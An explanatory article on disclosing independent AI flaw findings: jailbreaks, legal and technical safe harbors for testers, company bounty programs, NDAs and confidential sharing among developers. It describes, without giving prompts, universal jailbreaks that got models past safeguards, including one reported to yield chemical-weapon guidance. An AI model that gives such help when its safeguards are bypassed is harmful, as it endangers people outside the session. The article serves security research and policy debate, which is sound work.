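# Risks of protecting and publishing independent AI flaw findings

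## What independent AI flaw findings are and how they reach the public

An independent AI flaw finding is an outsider's discovery that a company's AI system can behave in a way that could cause harm. Academics, journalists, artists, hobbyists and professional security researchers make such discoveries. Each one raises the questions of whether the finder should be protected from the company's lawyers and account moderators, and how much of the finding the public should see.

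A flaw is any weakness or unwanted behaviour of an AI system that could cause harm, whether or not it is a security bug. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which surveys existing reporting channels and proposes a common one, defines flaws more formally as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A behaviour can count as a flaw even if nobody acted maliciously or has been harmed yet. Three invented examples show the range. A chatbot asked about a local bakery gives out the owner's home phone number, which was in its training data (a privacy leak). A program that screens job applications gives two otherwise identical CVs different scores because the names differ (biased output). A homework helper for children, set up to avoid discussing gambling, explains betting odds when a child asks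 in a language its makers barely tested (a safeguard failure).

Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. They include training the model to refuse, classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), limits on who gets access, and account monitoring. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak may work for only a single answer, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful help, so whoever has it can keep asking. Longpre and colleagues use "universal flaws" in a different sense, to mean flaws that affect many companies' systems at once.

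An independent tester examines an AI system without being employed or directed by its developer. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, place evaluators on a spectrum from a company's own staff (first party) through contractors it hires (second party) to people with no contractual relationship to it (third party), with grey areas in between. Even third-party testers, though, have usually accepted the company's terms of service, and much of their legal trouble comes from those terms.

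### The path of one finding

Suppose a graduate student discovers that a certain style of request gets a popular chatbot to write harassing messages it would normally refuse. *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), a guide from the disclosure-policy project disclose.io, divides the process into discovery, documentation and distribution. At the distribution stage, the student chooses whether to tell the company and whether to tell the public.

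An independent researcher who finds a flaw in an AI system has probably broken the company's rules by testing for it. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited jailbreaking and similar tests. The most likely punishment is a closed account. They knew of suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended one artist who was documenting what he called its "visual plagiarism problem". In such cases, lost subscription fees soon came to hundreds of dollars, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account.

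A company could also sue for breach of contract, since its terms bind the user. It could also invoke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, which allows civil suits over unauthorized access, or Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which concerns getting around technical locks on copyrighted works. It is unclear how well either statute fits someone typing prompts into a chatbot, but companies have tried the argument. When the New York Times sued OpenAI, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's probing of its model amounted to hacking. At this stage, only the student and anyone else who has found the same trick can misuse the finding. But the person may not really be a student, and the prompts alone may not reveal that.

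The finder then writes a report, which Longpre and Appel want to include the system, timestamps, the policy that the flaw violates, and a description of how to reproduce it. The description would also be the most useful part to an attacker. In the 2026 survey of 12 reporting systems, Longpre and colleagues found forms with 7 to 53 fields, and only three systems that accepted anonymous reports. A named report is in effect a signed account of breaking the terms of service, and the company could use it as grounds for a ban or a claim. The report might also leak. Project Zero (2019), Google's team for finding bugs in widely used software, by default does not share its reports with third parties, partly because it has seen wider sharing raise the risk of leaks.

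While the company works on a fix, the student depends on its goodwill. Several companies promised in 2024 not to pursue researchers who acted in good faith (roughly, to improve safety and in a way meant to avoid harm), but Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide who qualified. Meanwhile, other people who know the trick can keep using it. If it also works on rival chatbots, their makers may never hear of it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.

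Publication makes the finding available to everyone, including people who could never have made it themselves. It can also expose the student to a new dispute. Most bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders for reports, let the company decide whether details are ever published, so a tester who took the money and then published might face a contract claim. A recent case in ordinary software suggests how heated these disputes can get. In *A shared responsibility* (2026), Microsoft's security team condemned the release of six vulnerabilities without prior notice. It added that the company's Digital Crimes Unit would keep bringing cases against attackers "and those that enable their criminal activity". The team did not say whether that phrase covers the people who published the vulnerabilities.

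Many finders publish flaws without reporting them first. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that many jailbreaks go straight onto social media, partly because reporting channels are so hard to find.

### Full disclosure, coordinated disclosure and non-disclosure

Software security had this argument decades earlier. In 1993 the mailing list Bugtraq began to carry open discussion of security holes, which had until then mostly stayed on closed lists of experts. The practice became known as full disclosure. CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, defines it in *Disclosure Choices* as releasing all information about a vulnerability to the public, typically with code that demonstrates the attack and sometimes with no warning to the vendor. Rauch (1999), a founder of the company that ran Bugtraq, defended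 the practice in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*. Rauch argued that people who keep a hole quiet assume the honest reporter found it first, when attackers have often known about it for months or years. The version Rauch defended was milder than its reputation, since Bugtraq encouraged its posters to notify the vendor first. Opponents thought the lists were arming amateurs. ZDNet's *CERT to disclose software flaws* quotes the security expert Marcus Ranum telling a conference that full disclosure was creating "armies and armies of script kiddies", meaning people who run attack tools they could not have written.

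Non-disclosure is at the other extreme. The finder and perhaps the vendor keep everything private, sometimes under a signed agreement, in the hope that attackers will not find the same flaw. CERT/CC points out that data on the outcomes are hard to get because the cases are hidden, so nobody can properly compare non-disclosure with the alternatives. Coordinated disclosure developed as a middle course, in which the finder tells the vendor first and the public later, usually after a fix is released or a deadline passes. CERT/CC moved in this direction in 2000, when it announced a policy of publishing the vulnerabilities it received. Vendors long called the approach "responsible disclosure", which implied that anyone who did otherwise was irresponsible. Microsoft dropped that name in *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), citing the long-running dispute with supporters of full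 disclosure.

Who controls the timing remained unsettled under the new name. Google's researchers had let vendors set it for over a decade, and Project Zero describes the results as poor, with many fixes taking more than six months and some never arriving. The team therefore set a deadline of 90 days, after which it would publish whether or not a fix existed. By July 2025 it had published only 95 of 2,131 vulnerabilities before users had a patch. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes for Project Zero that language models now help attackers find the same bugs sooner and work out an attack from a patch almost at once. The team will therefore shorten its deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) set deadlines of 30 days for serious bugs and 45 for the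 rest, starting in January 2027. Both companies' deadlines apply to bugs that their own researchers find in software, not to jailbreaks that someone finds in Gemini or Claude.

### Legal and technical safe harbors

A legal safe harbor is a promise not to take legal action against testers who keep to stated rules. In the version Longpre and colleagues drafted in 2024, the company gives up any copyright-circumvention claim, treats the research as authorized under the anti-hacking law, and waives the terms of service that would forbid it. If someone else sues the tester, the company makes it known that the research was in good faith. The company could still close the tester's account, so Longpre and colleagues also proposed a technical safe harbor, in which the company promises not to suspend or block such testers' accounts, or promises to restore them after review. Universities or other outside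 bodies could vet testers in advance, or the company could run a transparent appeals process afterwards.

These promises bind only the company that makes them, so a tester who tries the same prompt on four companies' chatbots needs four promises. A company also cannot waive criminal law. That matters most for sexual images of children, where generating or even possessing the evidence may be a crime whatever the motive. HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programs for other companies, now offers its clients ready-made wording for two safe harbors, one for conventional security research and one for AI research. Clients can adopt either or both. The AI version launched in January 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor*, 2026).

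Protecting a tester and publishing a finding are separate decisions. A company could promise never to sue and still insist that the details stay secret permanently, while a tester with no protection can post a jailbreak anonymously. The risks differ too. Protection may shelter someone who wanted the harmful output all along, even if nothing is published. Publication can lead to harm even when the tester is honest, because readers may misuse the finding. Safe harbor rules tend to cover publication as well as protection. The 2024 draft, for example, asks testers to keep details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. But one can favour broad protection and very little publication, or the reverse, and an argument against one is not necessarily an argument against the other.

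### How an AI flaw differs from a software bug

Coordinated disclosure assumes that there will be a patch. An ordinary bug is a mistake in code, which a programmer can correct and users can remove from their machines by installing the update. A jailbreak exploits behaviour that a model picked up in training, and there is usually no faulty line to correct. The developer can retrain the model or add a filter, but either may make the bad output rarer without ending it. A reworded prompt may still get through, and a filter strict enough to catch the rewordings may also block harmless requests. Because a fix can be partial, Longpre and Appel want reports on a model's outputs to state how often the unwanted output appears across relevant prompts. Agreeing on whether a flaw is fixed is therefore harder for a model than for ordinary software, where, Silvanovich writes, it can already take several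 rounds of messages with a vendor, and Project Zero has stopped making its deadlines depend on the answer.

A finder may also have to tell many developers. A technique that works on one company's model often works on others, so publishing once the first company has responded can expose the rest. Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more of filling in forms. Flaws that affect many developers are common in AI. Software has had them too, such as Spectre and Meltdown, a pair of processor flaws that Project Zero treated as a rare exception, extending its deadline to 216 days.

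Fixes do little for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The developer can release a better version but cannot recall the copies already taken, and an attacker has no reason to upgrade. Withholding the details until a fix is ready therefore improves safety less than it would for a hosted chatbot. Openness also helps testers, who can work on their own machines without risking an account suspension. Longpre and colleagues give this as one reason so much of the early research used Meta's Llama models.

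Project Zero defends releasing details of unfixed software bugs partly by arguing that each report typically covers one step in a longer attack, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could have managed without the report. This defence may hold for some AI flaws, but it can't be assumed to hold for all of them, because people may be able to use a jailbreak written in ordinary language simply by copying it.

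Critics raise four objections to protecting testers and publishing their findings. Attackers could claim a protection meant for researchers. Published jailbreaks could reach people who would misuse them but could not have found them alone. Some findings are information hazards, meaning true information whose spread could enable or cause harm, and these are dangerous even in a careful report. Finally, there is no settled definition of good-faith AI research, so the scope of any promise to protect it is unclear.

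## The case for protecting testers and publishing what they find

Supporters of protection think AI products become safer when people the companies neither employ nor select can test them and tell others what they found. They argue that outsiders find flaws a company's own staff miss, and that company rules deter careful testers but barely deter criminals. They also argue that publishing findings pushes developers to fix flaws and lets users and lawmakers judge the products for themselves.

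The best-known versions of this case argue for much less than full disclosure. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) warn that attackers could use a powerful jailbreak posted on social media before the developer fixes it. Both look for such jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper works at MATS, an AI safety research non-profit, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments. They complain that someone who finds a dangerous jailbreak and wants to behave responsibly has no good way to do so.

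### The 2024 review and open letter

In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues published their safe harbor proposal alongside an open letter asking AI companies to protect good-faith research. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, published the announcement. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed the letter, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief by some of the same people. The signatories could cite a pledge that leading AI companies had made at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems.

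The paper behind the letter reviewed the published policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere, each represented by its main system at the time. Longpre and colleagues recorded whether each company offered researchers special access, ran a bug bounty, and provided a legal safe harbor. They also checked whether it explained how it enforced its rules, gave reasons when it blocked someone, and heard appeals. Because the review covered only published policies, it shows what the companies had committed to, and their treatment of testers in practice could be better or worse.

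None of the seven companies had a full safe harbor for research on how models behave. OpenAI came closest. After reading an early draft of the paper, it widened its existing promise to include "academic model safety research," though the scope remained ambiguous. Anthropic and Meta protected only security research. Cohere allowed "intentional stress testing" if the tester reported any forbidden outputs immediately, but it made no explicit promise not to sue. Inflection and Midjourney had neither a safe harbor nor a bounty.

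Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had an appeals process for users they had penalized. These processes may not have helped much, since Midjourney also suspended researchers most often. Apart from the artist's case, Longpre and colleagues withheld the details of most of the suspensions they knew of to keep the researchers anonymous. That is understandable, but it prevents others from checking whether the companies were punishing research or something else.

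The proposal was for every developer to adopt both a legal and a technical safe harbor, covering any behaviour the usage policy forbids. The conditions that matter most to the argument are that the company would not be the sole judge of good faith and could not restrict research because the results might hurt its interests. Testers' actions would be judged afterwards against stated rules to decide whether they were protected, so supporters say the proposal would not shelter criminals.

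### What the companies accept now

The 2024 scores are out of date because the companies have since rewritten their policies. Some now pay for reports of AI problems that are not conventional security bugs, but most still exclude jailbreaks.

In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public safety bounty that covers, for example, attacks that hijack an AI agent and make it leak its user's data. The bounty excludes jailbreaks, which the company handles through private campaigns. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned its campaign on biological risks into an ongoing program and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Testers must apply, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

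Anthropic's bug bounty policy of May 2026 also excludes jailbreaks, but it gives an email address for reporting them. The company says it will generally presume good faith in people who follow the policy, but it still reserves "final and sole discretion" over who is acting in good faith, the clause that drew criticism in 2024. Its promise not to sue covers research that follows the policy, so someone who emails a jailbreak may wonder whether the promise applies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave raise this doubt about such exclusions in general.

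Anthropic has two other routes for reporting jailbreaks. One is a private program, under an NDA, for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other, newer program runs through HackerOne and covers jailbreaks that get one model, Claude Fable 5, to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit to the newer program without an NDA, share their findings with other developers, and publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. It doesn't pay, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it by far the most open program of its kind and want similar programs for other dangers.

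Google launched a dedicated AI reward program in October 2025, but it excluded jailbreaks, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google wants people to report harmful content with the feedback tools inside its products. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) explains that these tools capture details, such as the model version, that Google's safety teams need for a diagnosis. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them, they found a thumbs-down button with labels like "Offensive/Unsafe" and a form for reporting unlawful content. Neither let them describe a method rather than a single bad answer, and neither guaranteed a response. These tools seem adequate for reporting a rude reply but useless for reporting a universal jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Meta also excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure program.

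Smaller companies follow a similar pattern. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities of any kind. The policies mentioned jailbreaks 11 times, and only three companies accepted them. Safe harbor language was more common, appearing in about two thirds of the 48 policies that mentioned AI vulnerabilities and 18% of those that did not.

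Google, for example, defends the exclusion by saying that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that fully preventing jailbreaks may be "completely infeasible" (quoted in Piao et al.). The first reason makes sense when a user tricks a chatbot into swearing, but it is weak when the user seeks help with a weapon, because the people at risk are outside the session.

### Where a dangerous finding can go

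In October 2025 Barton-Cooper found a universal jailbreak for a model made by xAI, now SpaceXAI. Under the company's bounty rules, model problems were to be reported to a safety email address, so Barton-Cooper emailed it redacted evidence that the model had given guidance on making a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the only response was an automated reply.

A tester in this position could instead join a private bounty, if one exists and the company lets them in. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that an NDA can stop a jailbreak from leaking before there is a fix, but they object that these agreements have no end date. Anthropic's private program, for example, forbids participants to discuss even fixed jailbreaks without the company's consent. It is also unclear whether someone who has signed may warn a second company whose model has the same flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave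 write that many jailbreakers publish on X instead.

In 2025, Longpre and Appel, presenting the 34-author paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, wrote that many researchers either report nothing, so nobody can fix the flaw, or tell only one developer when several are affected. They do not say how many flaws go unreported, and it is hard to see how anyone could count them.

The consultations for the 2026 survey of reporting systems offer some support. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues consulted did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or which one applied to a given flaw. Several times, researchers with a flaw that affected more than one developer asked the team where to report it. Others probably gave up without asking for advice.

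"Nowhere safe to report" is a slight exaggeration now that Anthropic has an open program for one kind of jailbreak and an email address for the rest. It is still nearly true for someone who has a weapons-related jailbreak and won't sign an indefinite NDA.

### Outsiders find what insiders miss

The best-supported part of the case is that independent researchers find flaws in AI models after release. They have shown that safeguards could fail in languages with little training data, and that customers could remove safeguards through a company's own customization service. Longpre and colleagues list dozens of such papers. More recently, research by Barton-Cooper or Gleave found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public.

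Anthropic challenged outsiders to break safeguards it had built. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 participants held more than 300,000 conversations with the model. Four teams, one of them using a universal jailbreak, passed all eight levels and shared $55,000.

Employees might eventually have found the same flaws, and a company may know of a weakness and release the model anyway. Anthropic set up the challenge itself, so it shows the value of many outside testers but not that they need to be free of the company's control. Google's argument for outside testing is based on software. Richardson and Hansen (2023) wrote in *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI* that Google has long supported bug hunters because outside researchers discover some of the biggest vulnerabilities.

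Piao and colleagues compared the companies' disclosure policies with 320 publicly recorded AI incidents. Most of the incidents concerned harmful content, while the policies concentrated on technical attacks. Testers who look only for the flaws companies ask about will therefore tend to miss the kind of problem that most often reaches the public.

### Whether fear deters careful testers

Supporters of protection argue that strict terms of service drive away people who would report flaws but don't stop people who would exploit them. Academics who break the terms risk losing an account they often need for other research. They also work under their own names and have university lawyers to consider. A criminal can ignore the terms and open another account if banned.

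The evidence for protecting testers comes mostly from researchers themselves. Longpre and colleagues gathered it through informal discussions among themselves and with other colleagues. Researchers described waiting to see what happened to whoever went first, choosing tamer topics over ones they thought more important, and sharing sensitive results only with close contacts. Longpre and colleagues also emailed OpenAI to ask whether its usage policy exempted research, but received no answer.

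They admit that the sample is skewed. It includes only people who went ahead with safety research and leaves out anyone who was frightened off entirely, so the true effect could be larger than it looks. But these are also the people asking for protection, and they give no count of abandoned projects. They also say that OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly.

One objection is that testers don't need protection, since academics already publish jailbreak papers all the time. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) reply in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that much of this work comes from labs with direct connections to the companies they test, and that thousands of less connected researchers may be unwilling to take the risk. This is plausible, but they give no figures to support it.

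Later evidence is thin too. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that reluctance to test AI systems creates risk for everyone. She said the US Justice Department's 2022 policy against prosecuting good-faith security research does not necessarily cover all AI research. HackerOne earns its money from outside testing, so it has an interest in this argument. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote an internet commenter who was interested in OpenAI's biological bounty but thought the NDA "a lot to ask". This is only one comment, but it suggests that secrecy terms can put people off, as lawsuits can.

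The clearest figure on researchers deterred by legal risk comes from social media. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2023 Ars Technica report that more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X for fear that Elon Musk might sue them. By then, social media researchers had seen lawsuits and cease-and-desist letters. AI testers have mostly had their accounts closed, so they may fear lawsuits less, though losing an account is a more immediate threat to their work.

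Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks to help with attacks. So the rules do not stop everyone. They may still stop or slow the less determined, but nobody in this debate has measured how many. Klyman and colleagues go too far when they write that safety testing brings no additional safety risks because foreign adversaries would find the flaws anyway. Some adversaries would find some of them, which is a good reason to want testing, but the added risk is still not zero.

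### What publication adds

A developer can ignore a private report, as Barton-Cooper's experience with SpaceXAI suggests. Piao and colleagues describe an older case in which a research team told several suppliers of commercial language models about a weakness in how their systems read text. The team got little response, and most of the suppliers did not fix the weakness at the time.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may leave jailbreak reports unanswered partly because of their lawyers, since a written record of a known danger could later help someone sue for negligence. They note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm, then retreated from that position. The testimony shows that OpenAI worries about liability, but not that any company has left a report unanswered for that reason.

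The argument that publication, or the threat of it, produces fixes relies heavily on evidence from software, above all Project Zero's experience with deadlines. The nearest AI examples are changes to company policies, and in neither did a published jailbreak force a developer to repair a model. OpenAI widened its legal promise after seeing a critical draft. Anthropic opened its cyber jailbreak program after the US government reportedly suspended access to Fable 5, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave infer that outside pressure explains why that program is so much more open than the one for weapons. They may be right, but a company could also reasonably think that a biological jailbreak is more dangerous to discuss.

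The software comparison also assumes that the developer can produce a fix by the deadline. Google has described fixing jailbreaks as long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, and argue that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. If they are right, deadlines make sense for at least those jailbreaks, but developers must receive the examples before they can use the defences.

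Companies advertise the safety of their models based on internal tests. According to Stanford HAI's brief, neither governments nor independent researchers can validate the results, because the companies do not release evaluations that others could reproduce. Outside findings are therefore some of the only evidence that customers and legislators can use to check a company's claims. Longpre and colleagues say such findings have already informed policy debates, including the one over whether open models are less safe than closed ones.

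A legislator mainly needs to know that a safeguard failed, how serious the failure was and whether the company fixed it, while another researcher needs enough of the method to repeat the test. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but let testers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. They would also let testers notify governments and other affected developers. Longpre and colleagues worry more about excessive caution, which they say leaves research isolated and hard to reproduce. Publishing only general descriptions would serve most of the democratic purpose of openness but little of the scientific purpose.

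### Whether invited testing is enough

Companies can answer that they already let outsiders test their models. OpenAI, for instance, has a network of external testers and offers bounties. Longpre and colleagues call such efforts laudable, especially when they include free credits for using the models, but say they cannot replace independent access.

They reply in part that companies choose whom to admit, often do not tell applicants that they have been rejected, and in some cases may have too few staff to read the applications. Among the researchers they spoke to, there was "a strong impression" that knowing someone at OpenAI helped. This is weak evidence of favouritism, but better evidence is impossible to find when a company never explains its rejections. Even without favouritism, a small group of testers will cover fewer languages, professions and ways of using the product.

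According to CyberScoop, OpenAI vets the members of its network of testers, commissions their work and decides who gets which job, and some members may contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. A tester who wants to be asked back has a reason to be agreeable, even if nobody at the company applies pressure. Longpre and colleagues compare this to financial auditing, where research has found conflicts of interest when auditors are not independently selected, so they want outside bodies to vet testers.

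Gleave's experience suggests that testers with inside connections also have limited influence. FAR.AI tests models before release for several leading developers and has personal contacts at others. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that the companies listen but dispute how serious the findings are, set their own timetable for improving safeguards, and do not guarantee that they will act.

Supporters have mostly asked companies to change voluntarily, but some doubt that this will work. Klyman and colleagues write that multiple companies have indicated they will not change their policies until the government compels them to. Their memo therefore asked Congress to extend a proposed safe harbor for social media research to cover generative AI.

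## The case for closed testing and confidential reports

Developers who run closed testing programs agree with supporters of open testing that outsiders find flaws a developer's own staff miss, and they pay outsiders to look. But they think that once a model could help someone make a weapon or attack a hospital's computers, only a few people should test it or learn the results. They also want the developer to know each of these people by name and all of them to sign a confidentiality agreement.

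### Why fewer people might be safer

A universal jailbreak becomes more dangerous, and more valuable to whoever holds it, as the model behind it improves, even if the holder gains no skill. In a weak chatbot, it might produce a clumsy answer that is worse than what a search engine could find. In a model with expert knowledge of biology, it could give someone help that they could not have found or understood alone.

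Testing for weapons-related flaws also creates dangerous material. To show that a jailbreak works, a tester has to get the model to answer questions it should refuse, so a good report contains a working method and perhaps some harmful answers. Everyone who handles the report could leak it, and a leak can't be undone. If each of *n* people has an independent chance *p* of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1%, the chance is about 10% for ten people and 87% for 200. The 1% is invented, and people don't leak independently of one another, but the risk grows with the number of people on any realistic assumption.

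Software researchers accept secrecy because it ends when the flaw is patched or the deadline passes. Secrecy about a jailbreak may have no such end point, since a fix is often partial and other developers' models may share the flaw. Even an account of how an old defence failed might help someone attack the new one. Defenders of closed testing can therefore argue for the NDAs without an end date that Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to, although the argument is much stronger for some jailbreaks than for others.

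A short list of known testers also keeps account monitoring useful. The developer can treat anyone else who keeps asking about pathogens as a possible attacker, without first checking whether the person is a researcher.

Only people who know about a flaw can leak it, however. A tester who tries for a week and finds nothing has very little to leak, and each extra tester improves the odds of finding the flaw before an attacker does. Closed programs usually restrict both who may test and who learns the results, but the risk of leaks is a much stronger reason for the second restriction than for the first.

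### Who holds this view

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) contains one of the clearest statements by a developer of the case for closed testing. The company wants to be publicly accountable but will not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It would rather give chosen evaluators deep access and have them share evidence and "reasoned conclusions" with everyone else.

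Anthropic has an open program for cyber jailbreaks, and OpenAI has a public safety bounty. Both keep their strictest terms for biology and similar dangers, so their practice supports closed testing and confidential reports for certain subjects more than for outside testing in general.

The position of biosecurity specialists is harder to establish. Some work under these arrangements. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, is one of Anthropic's evaluators, and OpenAI invites biology testers from a list of people it trusts. But specialists can accept confidential work without believing that all such work should be confidential. The evidence on officials is also indirect. Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to partner with independent outside auditors or evaluators. That is official support for selected examiners, but a government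 could favour them and still want other people to be free to test.

### How a closed bounty works

OpenAI invites a vetted list of "trusted bio red-teamers" (people who attack systems to find their weaknesses) to its biology bounty and also reviews new applications, according to *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). The short application asks for a name, an affiliation and relevant experience, and applicants must already have a ChatGPT account. Those OpenAI accepts sign an NDA and join a dedicated testing platform.

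For GPT-5.5, testers had the narrow task of finding a single prompt that would get the model to answer five biological safety questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. The first person to get all five answered would receive $25,000, and OpenAI could make smaller awards for partial success. The NDA covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". That wording seems to include messages in which OpenAI disputes a finding, so a tester who thought the company had wrongly dismissed a report could not publish the exchange.

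These terms have changed little since July 2025, when OpenAI (2025) opened a round with ten biology and chemistry questions. It offered $25,000 for one prompt that answered them all and $10,000 for the first team to do it with several. OpenAI (2025) offered the same rewards for GPT-5 that autumn, again under an NDA. The larger change came in July 2026, when OpenAI doubled the reward. Late that month it also dropped GPT-5.5 from the program, leaving GPT-5.6 as the only model in scope.

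OpenAI did not say whether anyone had won the earlier prize when it announced the increase. The larger prize could mean that the safeguards had become very hard to break, that too few good testers had applied, or that OpenAI now thought a successful jailbreak would do more damage. A customer or legislator would draw different conclusions from each explanation. OpenAI could publish the number of participants and successes without revealing any prompts.

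Anthropic has kept some of its tests closed. It ran an invite-only program with HackerOne before focusing its bounty on universal jailbreaks in fields such as weapons and cybersecurity. In one bounty, Anthropic gave testers ten forbidden questions and asked them to break a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers. A jailbreak counted as universal only if the model gave detailed answers to all ten. The 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none found a universal jailbreak.

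In the public challenge of February 2025, by contrast, four teams succeeded. The two results suggest caution about a closed bounty that nobody wins, because the outcome may reflect either the strength of the system or the small number of testers. They do not show that a public challenge is better at finding jailbreaks, since Anthropic had changed both the classifiers and the task by then.

That May, Anthropic (2025) went back to a closed format and offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of classifiers it had not yet released. This is the strongest case for closed testing, because the company can fix a weakness before any customer or attacker uses the product. Participants then moved to a new invite-only program for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said it limited entry so that it could answer submissions promptly. Secrecy may also have mattered, but the stated reason was a lack of staff time,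 which a company could address by hiring more reviewers.

A company can also learn who its testers are without choosing them in advance. Anthropic's bounty for conventional security bugs requires testers to open accounts with an email address issued by HackerOne and to add their HackerOne name to each request, so the company can separate their traffic from everyone else's. A similar system for jailbreaks would let a company admit many more testers and still identify them, but the company would not know what they would do with the answers they received.

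In closed safeguard bounties, the developer writes the questions, judges the answers, sets the smaller awards and controls what becomes public. Public claims get a little more scrutiny. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that in June 2026 a well-known jailbreaker, Pliny the Liberator, posted screenshots of what he described as a jailbreak of Fable 5, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real one. Readers could examine both the screenshots and Anthropic's reasons. If the dispute had arisen under an NDA like OpenAI's, they would probably never have heard of it.

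### Whether secrecy keeps a jailbreak secret

An NDA binds only the people who sign it, so someone else can still discover the same jailbreak and post it. Anthropic evidently expects this, since in 2025 it began accepting reports of biology-related universal jailbreaks that people had seen on social media.

The value of secrecy therefore depends heavily on how soon someone else would find the same flaw. If a jailbreak combines tricks that are already public, as many of those in Barton-Cooper's or Gleave's research did, attackers may well have it already, and secrecy mostly keeps customers and other developers uninformed. If 183 skilled people have failed to get past a defence, the first method that works is probably known to few others and worth keeping secret. Closed testing makes the most sense for the best-defended systems and less for the ordinary jailbreaks most testers find, yet a company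 can put both under the same NDA.

### Sharing among developers

Companies can share a finding with each other and still keep it confidential. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, was set up partly so that developers could warn one another. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told Congress that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

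All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information they may exchange. The first is vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks and attempts to corrupt a model's training data. The second is threats, such as signs that a particular group is trying to break into or manipulate a model. The third is "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with a biological weapon or to act without human direction. The Forum had already tried something similar on a small scale, by alerting researchers at other firms to jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing and to OpenAI's reports on misuse.

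Competing companies needed a legal agreement to share this information, because they risk breaking antitrust law when they coordinate and worry about giving away trade secrets. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, the Forum's agreement deals with both problems, and members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They have also used the agreement to work out how models should answer "dual-use" prompts in biology and cybersecurity, which have both harmless and harmful purposes.

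Confidential sharing between developers may be the best answer to the complaint that someone who finds a flaw has to tell a dozen companies separately. One report could reach six of the largest developers without being published. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence of such sharing, but outsiders would be unlikely to see it if it were confidential.

However, the Forum's update gives no figures on how many jailbreaks members have shared or how quickly, and it does not report whether any recipient fixed a model as a result. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online discussion of safety research, pointed out that the full agreement between members is not public, so it is unclear how, or whether, anyone would enforce it. The commenter thought private channels could still be useful, because a company's lawyers might let staff share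 with other labs what they would never let them publish.

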